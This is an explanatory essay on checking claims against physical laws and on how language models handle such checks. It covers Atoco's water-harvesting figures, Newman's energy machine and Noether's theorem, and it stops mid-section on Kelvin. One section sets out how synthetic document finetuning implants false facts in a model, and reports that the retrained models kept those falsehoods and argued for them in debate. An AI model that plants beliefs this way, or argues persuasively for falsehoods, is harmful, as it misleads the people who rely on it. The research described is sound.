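# Checking factual claims against physical laws and other hard constraints in AI models

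## What it means to check a claim against a law

Fact-checking usually means comparing a statement with what reliable sources have published. Some statements can also be checked against hard limits such as conservation of energy, the rule that units must agree, and the rules of arithmetic. A statement that breaks one of these limits is false no matter who makes it or repeats it, and a calculation can show this even when nobody has published anything on the particular case. Patent examiners and engineers have long checked claims this way. Researchers now study whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same, either unaided or with other software doing the steps that must be exact.

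A *claim* here is a statement about the world that is true or false, such as "this device makes 1,000 litres of water a day from air". The device comes from Atoco, whose founder, Omar Yaghi, shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can soak up water vapour and release it when heated. Atoco's *AWH* page for data centres gives a capacity of up to 1,000 litres a day for a unit that runs entirely on low-grade waste heat. In January 2026, AgTechNavigator's *Water from air* (2026) reported the figure as part of a plan for commercial rollout. By June, Shah's *Nobel laureate Omar Yaghi invents device to generate water from thin air* (2026) had reported that the system "can generate" that much, even in some of the driest places on Earth. Judged by its sources, the claim looks credible.

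The other way to judge the claim is to ask whether it could be true. Air at 30 °C and 20% relative humidity holds about 6 grams of water per cubic metre, so to collect a thousand litres a day the machine must take in at least 165,000 cubic metres of air, or nearly two cubic metres a second. A large fan can manage that. Energy is the tighter limit. Turning a litre of water into vapour takes about 2.4 megajoules, and a machine that uses heat to drive water out of the crystals, and uses the heat only once, needs at least that much for every litre. A thousand litres a day therefore requires about 28 kilowatts of continuous heat. Any sizeable data centre gives off far more than that, so the claim passes this check.

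The claim was still not true of any machine that Atoco had shown. Ubergizmo's *This Machine Makes Nearly 80 Gallons of Water a Day* (30 November 2026) reported that the company's demonstration in Irvine, California, produced up to about 300 litres a day, using waste heat equivalent to that of a 20-kilowatt data centre. A device from Yaghi's group, running on sunlight alone, had collected 46.7 millilitres a day in a three-day field test in Saudi Arabia. The 1,000-litre unit was still a target, which could be learned only from a closer reading of the sources and not from any calculation.

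### How training text shapes a model's answers

Developers train a language model to predict text. They split a very large body of text into short pieces called tokens and adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this first stage, pretraining, as fitting a probability distribution to text that inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Later stages reward some answers over others, but they start from the pretrained model.

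A model's answers therefore depend partly on *textual prevalence*, which is how often a claim appears in its training text or in the text a user shows it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models whose training text can be inspected, accuracy on factual questions rises with the number of times that text mentions the person or thing asked about. The relationship is loose, however. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts from training text into models, found that frequent facts were easier to recall overall, but that models also learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

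How often a claim appears is usually a good guide to whether it is true, because people who know the boiling point of water all write the same number, while people who get it wrong tend to write different ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability a model assigned to the correct solution as a share of the total it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

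When the errors were random, the correct solution's share reached 59% in a model of 86 million parameters; smaller models showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being shorter. A false rule of a different construction did lose share to the correct solution, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results. These models are also tiny by current standards. Still, the contrast between random and consistent errors fits the expectation that mistakes dilute each other only when they differ.

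Shared mistakes are fairly common outside the laboratory. In 2017 Ubergizmo and others reported that an earlier solar harvester produced 2.8 litres of water a day per kilogram of crystal. That figure was a computer model's projection, and the prototype held 1.34 grams of crystal. Uneven coverage also causes errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work in which false continuations become more probable than correct ones, particularly where the correct fact is rare or writers express it inconsistently.

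Theory gives some reason to think that laws could help. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts, from systematic ones, such as arithmetic. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. For systematic facts, the paper finds no statistical reason why pretraining must lead to errors. Physical laws are systematic, because a single rule covers cases that nobody has written about, such as a newly announced machine. But laws can't supply arbitrary facts, and much of what people ask about is closer to arbitrary than systematic.

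One can answer those questions by *deference to sources*, which means accepting or rejecting a claim because of who asserts it, without testing its content. Most people know most things this way. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, looked for the same habit in 13 models by showing them conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, each under the name of an invented source. As a group, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Showing the social media table twice under the same username reversed the ranking in all 13 models, so prevalence within a single prompt overrode deference.

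Neither habit involves looking at the content, and a model that can examine content does not always do so. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a statistic with an impossibly narrow 95% confidence interval, 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a proportion near 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. When asked to review the statistic alone, every model identified the flaw in at least 95% of trials, though most rarely caught a subtler impossibility in a marketing example. When such claims appeared in a message thread where four sources disagreed, impossible statistics added about 74% as much to a source's influence as valid ones did.

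### What a law can settle

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every true claim within its scope must satisfy. *Scope* means the conditions under which a law holds, such as a closed system or speeds far below that of light. Some constraints are firmer than others, but all are used to check claims in the same way. If the law is true, the case lies within its scope, and these two facts together imply that the claim is false, then the claim is false. A claim that agrees with the law has passed one test but may still be false for other reasons.

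Passing a test is stronger evidence that a claim is true when fewer false claims would also pass. Every true claim passes a sound test. If a fraction *q* of false claims also passes, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/*q*. For example, passing a test that half of all false claims would fail doubles the odds. A wrong birthday breaks no law of physics, so *q* is 1 for claims about birthdays, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

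A patent dispute from the 1980s shows how forceful a refutation can be and how much care it needs. Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The Patent Office's appeals board rejected the application in 1982. In a passage quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the board reasoned that the owner of such a motor could feed some of the output back into the input and run it forever with no external source of energy, and that "Such a machine is impossible."

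In *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit recounts that the lower court appointed a special master to examine the evidence. He had reports of tests at universities and elsewhere, and found it "overwhelming" that Joseph Newman's prototype put out more energy than it took in from outside. A checker who deferred to that finding would have accepted the claim. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, then tested the device between March and June 1986. In *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) found that input power exceeded output power under every condition they tried, with efficiency between 27% and 77%. They also noted that the device produced sharp electrical spikes to which many instruments do not respond correctly, which may explain why the earlier testers saw a surplus. Both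 the lower court and the Federal Circuit ruled against Newman.

The board's argument still had a gap. Newman's application attributed the extra energy to the atoms of the device itself. A machine that uses up its own material can give out more energy than its battery puts in without breaking any law, just as a match gives out more heat than the friction that lit it. Conservation of energy rules out a surplus only when there is no fuel, so the case against a hidden fuel rested on evidence. The special master had found nothing to corroborate Newman's theory, and the Bureau found no surplus to explain. Whether the law rules out a claim depends on the *system boundary*, the line that fixes what counts as going in and coming out. A refutation that doesn't state the boundary is incomplete, even when its conclusion is right.

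### Four verdicts that people confuse

"That can't be right" may mean that a claim describes something impossible, something nobody could do today, or something unlikely, or only that nobody has shown the claim to be true. Variants of the water claim illustrate the differences.

| Verdict | Meaning | A version of the water claim that fits | What would overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The claim breaks a hard constraint within its scope | The machine collects 1,000 litres a day from air that carries only 500 litres into it | An error about the law, its scope or the wording of the claim |
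| Infeasible with present technology | The claim breaks no law, but nobody can yet achieve the result | A unit the size of a shipping container collects 1,000 litres a day in a desert, using only the sunlight on its own roof | Better engineering |
| Improbable | The result is achievable but seldom happens | A first prototype runs at full output for a year without a fault | Good evidence that it did happen |
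| Unsupported | The evidence is too thin to accept or reject the claim | The planned unit will deliver its full 1,000 litres a day | A measurement |

The sunlit container is the case most likely to be wrongly labelled "impossible". Its roof measures about 15 square metres, and on a clear desert day each square metre receives some 25 megajoules. If all of that heat went into releasing water, and the machine used it only once, the yield would be about 150 litres. But the limit of 2.4 megajoules per litre applies only to machines that use the heat once. Water vapour gives its heat back when it condenses, and a better design could reuse it. At 20% humidity, the minimum energy set by the second law of thermodynamics is only about a tenth as high, and the roof receives enough sunlight to meet it. The correct verdict is therefore "infeasible with present technology", which an engineer might one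 day overturn.

A *feasibility judgment* is an estimate of whether anyone could achieve a claimed result with current knowledge and technology. *SFBench* (2026), a set of test claims for systems that make such judgments, requires a score and an explanation, which suits a question of degree. A result is either impossible or not, though we can be more or less confident that it is. "Unsupported", unlike the other three, describes the state of the evidence rather than the world, and it can apply alongside any of them until someone does the calculation or runs the test.

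### The order of the work

A check against a law has five steps, whether a person or a program carries them out.

1. Choose the laws that bear on the claim, and confirm that the case lies within their scope.
2. Translate the claim into quantities, units and a system boundary. Sentences leave a lot out (the water claim gives neither the humidity nor the source of heat), so the checker should take the *most favourable reading*: the choice of unstated conditions, within reason, under which the claim is easiest to satisfy. A claim that fails even then has little left to appeal to.
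3. Test the translated claim by calculating the result and comparing it with the limit.
4. Estimate how often the test itself goes wrong. It can produce a *miss*, which is a claim that breaks a constraint and gets through, or a *false alarm*, which is a sound claim that the checker flags.
5. Weigh the result against the sources. When a careful published measurement disagrees with a three-line calculation, the mistake may well be in the calculation, most often in the first two steps.

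A language model can attempt all of this by itself. In *neuro-symbolic checking*, the model only translates the claim into formal terms, and a program that follows exact rules tests it. Some systems combine the two approaches. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes one that examines each statement in a scientific argument as the model produces it, using both rule-based checks of fundamental laws and a neural network's assessment of meaning. A *physics-informed model* is a neural network whose training or structure includes known physical equations, so its predictions of airflow or temperature, for example, tend to satisfy those equations.

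## Whether models already tell the impossible from the unusual and the often repeated

A language model can reject a claim on physical grounds only if it has learned the relevant law, applies it when nobody mentions it, and does so even when its training text conflicts with the law. Experiments so far suggest that models have learned the everyday laws and usually apply them. But further training can replace a true statement with a false one, and models then rarely use their other knowledge to reject the false one unless asked to look for an error.

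### Impossible sentences and unlikely ones

The simplest test compares two sentences that differ in one word. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, gave 35 models pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". It would be odd for an explorer to give out a parking ticket, but impossible for a brake. A model got a pair right if it assigned the possible sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

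The pairs separate whether a word suits the topic from whether the event it describes is possible, which usually go together in ordinary text. "Brake" suits a sentence about cars but makes the event impossible, while "explorer" is unrelated to parking but leaves the event possible. Another set of sentences began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ended in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp", which let the researchers vary possibility, typicality and relatedness to the topic. Each comparison used 154 pairs in English or 57 in Mandarin.

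The models could generally tell the typical ending from an impossible one, though they did worse when the impossible word suited the topic ("medication") than when it did not ("stamp"). In the hardest comparison, between an impossible but related word and a possible but unrelated one, every model scored at or below chance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. Where models scored below 50%, relatedness was pulling them towards the wrong sentence, since guessing would have got half the pairs right.

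It is less clear how much this matters for checking claims. A brake can't issue a parking ticket because it isn't alive, and recognizing that takes no conservation law or calculation. The models were also base models, which have only been pretrained, and the researchers compared the probabilities of sentences instead of asking the models whether the events could happen. A sentence's probability depends on how common its words are as well as how likely the event is. A chat model asked directly whether a brake can issue a parking ticket would very likely answer no.

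The distinction may therefore exist inside a model without showing in its word probabilities. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it there. They used four categories, which they illustrate with ways to chill a drink: using ice is probable, using snow improbable, using fire impossible and using yesterday inconceivable. "Impossible" here means that the event breaks a law of nature, and "inconceivable" that the sentence doesn't make enough sense to be judged. (The ticket-writing brake counts as inconceivable.)

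As a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took pairs of sentences from two categories, subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The result is a direction that runs from one category towards the other. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

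In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. This was also true for deliberately misleading pairs, including pairs from the collection that Michaelov and colleagues used for their English sentences. So those models contained information about what is possible, but their word probabilities were a poor way to measure it.

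The directions appeared in a consistent order as models grew larger and trained for longer. The first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, and the next separated probable events from impossible ones. The direction separating improbable events from impossible ones appeared last, and children also learn this distinction last. A checker of surprising claims needs this distinction most.

A sentence's position along these directions also reflected how people classify it, and the sentences that fell between categories were the ones people disagreed about. This is encouraging for everyday events, but human judgment is a doubtful standard for physics. Joseph Newman's motor, for example, convinced the court's special master. A direction that matches human intuition may well share its mistakes. The method also only ranks two sentences against each other, and none of the sentences needs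 a calculation. The sunlit container from the previous section and the announced results in feasibility benchmarks would be much harder cases, because whether they are possible depends on numbers.

### Details that should not matter

A physical law determines which quantities affect an answer and which do not. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so it doesn't depend on the size of the room. A model that works from the law should assign the same confidence to its answer whatever the size of the room.

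In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) built 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one detail. The detail is an irrelevant quantity in some families, a distracting value with the same units as the answer in others, and the same quantity restated in different units in a few. They used a computer algebra program to prove for each family that the change could not alter the answer. They then measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer in each version.

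Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, calculated the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second in four versions of a problem, each with a different laboratory floor area. It correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the stated area increased from 10 to 80 square metres.

The researchers called a family "sensitive" if the probability fell by a factor of at least about 1.65 between the base version and any other version. Qwen was sensitive on 50.0% of 140 families, Llama-3.1-8B on 22.9%, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason at length on 27.1%. Qwen and Llama were both sensitive on only 25 families, so a shared set of problems does not explain most of the results.

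Distractors with the same units as the answer affected Qwen in 53.0% of families, compared with 34.3% for other irrelevant quantities. The probability of the correct answer fell most when the distractor almost equalled it. In a problem with a correct answer of 6.928, adding a torque of 6.9 newton-metres from a separate system reduced that probability by a factor of more than 20,000. Presumably much of it went to the distractor. Even a wall temperature of 18 °C reduced the probability of an answer of 18 newtons tenfold, although a temperature can't be a force.

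A simple classifier that read Qwen's hidden state before the model answered could partly predict which families were sensitive. Given one sensitive and one stable family, it would rank them correctly 76.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that read only how uncertain the model was about its next word scored 72.7%, a difference well within statistical error. The model's written reasoning predicted sensitivity less well, at 59.9%, and a language model acting as judge did no better than chance. A tidy written derivation is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence came from the law.

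In Qwen, the researchers also traced part of the cause to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling four heads in one layer removed the effect on 20 strongly sensitive families, and one of the four accounted for nearly all of this change. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. The same procedure had no reliable effect in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

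These models are small and some way behind the current ones. The study measured confidence, not errors, so a family can be sensitive even when every answer in it is right. It does establish that irrelevant numbers can shift a model's confidence even when its answer is correct, and claims in press releases come with many irrelevant numbers.

### Worlds with different laws

A model's correct answers to ordinary physics problems don't show whether it derived or remembered them, because its training text contains many textbooks and exam solutions. Zhang (2026) avoided this problem in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* by describing worlds in which the usual answers are wrong. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest public models in the first half of 2026 but now have successors.

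Each model received 10 or 12 observations in everyday language, such as a block that moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it. It had to find rules that explained them, without using words like "energy" or "friction" that would bring in standard physics. In a new session it restated the rules in a form that others could apply, and in another it used them to predict outcomes in new situations. Finally, it checked its own work for mistakes. A trial passed only if the rules, the restatement and every prediction were acceptable. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to form a compact, well-organised set.

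| World | How it differs from ours | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A steady push gives a steady speed, not an acceleration | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | Heavier things fall faster, and each substance has a natural place | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | Every measured quantity loses 1% of its value each second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

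The pass marks understate how well the models did at physics. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials of the F = mv world, but three of those trials failed only because its rules were badly organised. Other failures were errors in physics. In four of its five trials of the F = mv world, Gemini inferred ordinary acceleration from observations that showed none. In one trial of Aristotle's world, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber with no air, although a vacuum is impossible in Aristotle's physics.

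Decay World shows most clearly where the models went wrong. Of the 60 numerical predictions in the trials, none had a quantity changing in the wrong direction, but 23 gave the wrong amount, typically because the model assumed that some hidden energy was decaying and worked out the measured quantity from that. This makes a large difference for a spring, because its energy depends on the square of how far it swings. If the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would shrink by only about half a per cent, whereas the observed swing shrank by 1%.

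This tendency is partly useful for checking claims about the real world, because the models have learned standard physics so firmly that they apply it unasked, even when the evidence they are given rules it out. But a checker must also be able to set a familiar formula aside. The usual formula for kinetic energy fails for a particle close to the speed of light, and a model that applies it by default will get the check wrong. Five trials per model in each world are too few to support a ranking of the models, though the pattern of errors in Decay World is based on rather more data.

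The models usually missed their mistakes when they reviewed their own work. Among trials with a mistake in the rules, the restatement or the predictions, the model reported no mistake in 5 of 6 in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's world and 10 of 15 in Decay World.

A second model was not a dependable check either. Zhang had a Claude model and a GPT model grade the answers, and a human decided where they disagreed. The human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disagreements about Aristotle's world but in only 2 of 12 about the F = mv world, so choosing a judge by its results in one of these worlds would have meant choosing the worse one for the other. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes marked an answer as using a forbidden word when the word was not in the answer or not on the forbidden list.

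### A false law in the training text

In these invented worlds, the models had learned correct physics in training and had to set it aside for the task. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did the opposite. They trained models on falsehoods and tested whether the models would use their other knowledge to reject those falsehoods.

Their main method was *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training a model further on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen fact, often a false one. For each fact, the researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web documents, partly to stop the trained model from bringing up the subject in unrelated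 conversations. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually with one fact per copy of the model. Generating the documents for a fact cost about $80.

The 24 facts fell into four classes, by how plausible a model would find them beforehand.

| Class | Facts | Example | When challenged | Could a strict probe still tell it from a true fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Mostly held | No |
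| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

Some tests measured how much an implanted fact affected the model's answers on other tasks. One copy of the model had learned that cakes are baked at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few assumed quantities) of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Implanted facts affected such answers, but egregiously false ones did so less often. The false law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets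 around other stars.

Other tests challenged the false facts to see whether the model would keep them. The researchers warned the model that its recent training had included something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the fact over four turns of debate. The original Llama model, which had only read the false fact in its instructions, often dropped it when challenged. The retrained models mostly kept it, and in debate they often tried to persuade the other model.

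Finally, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a smaller model, the researchers trained a stricter probe on implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and untouched facts together, then tested it on a subject it had not seen. It could still pick out the subtle and egregious falsehoods. But the generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that, so the result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods.

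### Why the inverse cube law was brittle

The false law of gravity conflicts with many other things in a model's training data, while a false story about Roman concrete contradicts far fewer, most of them obscure. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the time a planet takes to circle the Sun would grow with the square of its distance. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 2.3 Earth years instead of the actual 1.88, which the inverse-square law predicts. Circular orbits would also be unstable, so a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling inwards or away.

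The evidence doesn't show that the model noticed such conflicts and worked out that the law must be false. The best predictor of whether a fact would take hold was the probability that the original model gave to the false version in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. A low probability could mean that the model had reasons against the false law, or just that it had read the correct formula thousands of times.

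The list of egregious facts points towards the second explanation. It includes the cakes baked at 450 °F and a third main island of New Zealand, neither of which breaks a law of nature. Facts count as egregious if they conflict with common knowledge, so their brittleness can't show that the models were testing claims against hard constraints.

Simple arithmetic might have shown that one subtle fact was inconsistent. In Slocum and colleagues' summary, the bedrock under Antarctica would rise by 15 metres a year once the ice had gone, and would complete 85% of a total rise of 500 to 550 metres within 25 years. That requires an average of at least 17 metres a year. If the training documents gave the same figures, a model could have found the inconsistency by calculating this rate and comparing it with the stated one.

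The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The paper describes this only briefly and prints no transcript, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Still, the result means that the model had retained the true law, and that the form of the question determined which law it used. Solving a physics problem requires a formula, which the recent training had supplied, while finding an error requires comparing the text with everything else the model has learned.

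The wording of that request also mattered. In some cases, a model was moderately better at finding the falsehood when the researchers told it that another model had written the text than when they told it that the text was its own. Audits of experimental protocols separately measure how often models find errors in realistic documents.

### Why thinking longer barely helped

Slocum and colleagues tested whether asking a model to think harder can bring out the true law, as asking it for criticism can. They used Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and six of the facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and earlier-event classes. The six did not include gravity. They told the model to think critically and to consider whether its beliefs conflicted with other things it knew. They also varied how long it thought, by asking for up to 30 steps, asking it to imagine spending anything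 from five seconds to a working day on the problem, or forcing a fixed number of tokens.

None of these methods consistently weakened the false facts. The model started from one version of a fact and ended with the other in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it produced the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, compared this with 450 °F, and chose 450 °F. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little incentive to re-examine firmly held facts. Telling a model to reason from "first principles" may also be unhelpful when a false statement has become one of those principles, because longer reasoning from a wrong premise mostly produces more wrong conclusions.

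The test was limited to about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Newer reasoning models can usefully think for much longer, and some may do better. Among models of the earlier generation, in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the implanted facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

Pointing out a contradiction did little either. The models tended to reply that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and kept both statements. The retrained models gave up the false fact much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model, which had never seen the false documents, moved about as far towards most of the falsehoods when the search result supported them. The models were deferring to the search result, whether it was true or false.

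The models learned the facts equally well whether the training documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened only the egregious facts. Consistent repetition was enough to implant the others, a nearly pure example of *textual prevalence*.

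A model's ability to recite a law is therefore a poor guide to whether it will apply that law against a claim repeated in its training data. It is safer to state the law and ask whether a given text breaks it, although someone still has to choose the right law. The check then depends less on which formula the model recalls most readily from its training.

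## Choosing which laws to apply and how firmly each one holds

Even with the right law, most refutations also rely on assumptions about the case. These assumptions are usually less certain than the law, and a refutation is only as firm as the least certain premise it relies on.

### Ranking constraints by what would have to be wrong

One way to rank constraints is by how much else would have to be wrong for a violation to be real. No discovery could make 7 times 8 equal 54. A machine that created energy would mean every well-tested theory of how machines work contains the same mistake. A solar cell that exceeded the limit for its type would only show that its design differs from the one the limit applies to.

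| Constraint | Scope | A claim it rules out | A true claim it seems to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and definitions | Everywhere, once the words have fixed meanings | In a city of 2 million, 60% are under 30 and 1 million are 30 or older | In one town, 70% of adults own a bicycle and 60% own a car (some own both) |
| Agreement of units | Any equation between physical quantities, written out in full | A stone dropped from height *h* lands after *h*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity | An electron has a mass of 511 kiloelectronvolts, a unit of energy (physicists often leave out the speed of light squared) |
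| Conservation laws | A closed system, or one where the checker counts everything that enters and leaves | A motor with no fuel drives a pump and recharges its own battery for ever | A heat pump delivers 3 kilowatt-hours of heat for each one of electricity (the rest comes from the outdoor air) |
| The second law of thermodynamics and limits derived from it | Large numbers of particles, counting the surroundings | A ship runs only on heat drawn from a sea of even temperature | A refrigerator moves heat from a cold place to a warm one (it uses electricity) |
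| Engineering limits | One design, material or method | An ordinary silicon solar cell turns 40% of unconcentrated sunlight into electricity | A cell made of several stacked materials turns 39% of it into electricity |
| Empirical regularities of a field | The kinds of case that people have examined | Solid candle wax floats on melted wax | Ice floats on water |

The second law ranks below conservation of energy because it describes what large numbers of particles do on average, and a handful of molecules can briefly violate it. *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (Kragh, 2016) recounts that the German physicist Rudolf Clausius stated in 1850 that no self-acting cyclic machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one. The condition "self-acting" means that this statement doesn't rule out refrigerators, which need outside power. Clausius later restated the law in terms of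 entropy, a measure of how far energy has become unavailable for doing work, which tends towards a maximum in an isolated system. Water in a freezer can lose entropy as it turns to ice because it isn't isolated, and the kitchen gains more entropy than the water loses.

An engineering limit, such as the one for water harvesters that use their heat once, usually comes from applying a more fundamental law to one design. An empirical regularity has the weakest basis. For example, most liquids shrink when they freeze, and someone who had never seen water, which expands, might mistake that pattern for a law.

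### Why conservation laws hold so firmly

Conservation laws are trusted largely because of their link with symmetry. In physics, a symmetry is a change that makes no difference to how things behave, such as doing the same experiment a day later. If gravity were 1% weaker on Mondays, that symmetry would fail, and someone could pump a tonne of water up a 100-metre tower on Monday and let it run down through a turbine on Tuesday. With a perfect pump and turbine, they would gain about 10 kilojoules a week from nothing, whereas they would gain no energy if gravity were the same every day.

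Emmy Noether proved the general connection in *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918). The mathematicians Felix Klein and David Hilbert had invited her to Göttingen in 1915, hoping she could help them with Einstein's new theory of gravity (Kosmann-Schwarzbach, *The Noether Theorems in Context*, 2020).

The theorem uses a function called the Lagrangian, *L*, from which physicists can derive a system's equations of motion. For a simple object it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Write *q* for the object's position and *v* for its velocity. If *L* does not depend on the date, the identity that Brown (2020), in *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?*, gives for this simple case becomes:

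d/d*t* (*v* ∂*L*/∂*v* − *L*) = −*v* × *E*, where *E* = ∂*L*/∂*q* − d/d*t* (∂*L*/∂*v*)

*E* here stands for an expression (not the energy) that equals zero whenever the object obeys its equation of motion. The right-hand side is then zero, so the quantity in the first bracket never changes. For an object of mass *m* and potential energy *V*, that quantity is ½*mv*² + *V*, the object's total energy. In the same way, momentum stays constant if the laws are the same in every place, and angular momentum stays constant if they are the same in every direction.

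Physicists often say that the symmetry explains the conservation law. *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (2021) quotes Eugene Wigner, who called symmetries "laws which the laws of nature have to obey". Brown doubts that the explanation goes only from symmetries to conservation laws. In a modern version of the theorem, conserved quantities also imply symmetries, and both come from the equations of motion. A checker need not settle this, because on either view a machine that creates energy would need equations unlike those that physicists have tested. Relativity and quantum mechanics replaced Newton's mechanics, but energy is still conserved in every setting where a machine might operate.

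Not every conservation law is this firm. *Tests of Conservation Laws* (Pich and Ramsey-Musolf, 2024) introduces a collection of experimental limits on violations of these laws, including those for electric charge and several particle counts. Some of the laws have already failed. For example, neutrinos change type in flight, so the number of each type is not constant. A checker should therefore record which quantity the law covers, because conservation laws vary widely in how firmly they hold.

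### Where energy accounts need care

Noether's theorem also has conditions. Brown considers a particle slowed by friction, whose equation of motion is *m* d*v*/d*t* = −*kv*, where *k* is the strength of the friction. The equation is the same at every time and place, yet the particle steadily loses energy and momentum. The equation in its usual form has no Lagrangian, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The particle is an open system because its energy passes into the surroundings as heat, and the equation leaves the surroundings out.

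*Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021) points out that few real systems are closed, but one can enlarge the system until conservation is exact. Otherwise the checker has to count whatever crosses the boundary, which is easy to forget when it is invisible. For example, burning a litre of petrol, which weighs about 0.75 kilograms, produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The added mass comes from oxygen that the engine takes from the air, and a checker that left it out would wrongly conclude that the figures violate conservation of mass.

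Enlarging the system stops working at the scale of the universe. Light from distant galaxies stretches to longer wavelengths as space expands, and so loses energy. In *Energy Is Not Conserved*, the physicist Sean Carroll accepts that the total energy of a fixed number of photons falls. An article in Scientific American argues instead that the stretching, properly interpreted, leaves each photon's energy unchanged. Hilbert asserted in 1918 that general relativity has no energy equations of the ordinary kind, and Noether's paper explained why.

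This exception does not help an inventor. Physics Van's *Where Does Energy go in Cosmic Redshift?* (2016) explains that energy stays exactly constant in ordinary local physics. Even if the expansion of space did affect light crossing a 10-metre laboratory, the light would lose less than one part in 10²⁵ of its energy.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tried to work out how long ago the Earth had solidified. His paper *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) starts from the fact that rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out. He supposed that the planet began uniformly hot and that heat has since moved through it only by conduction, as it does along a poker. The cooled outer layer then thickens with time, and the temperature near the surface rises less steeply with depth. Measuring that steepness, *G*, gives the age:

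*t* = Δ*T*² / (π κ *G*²)

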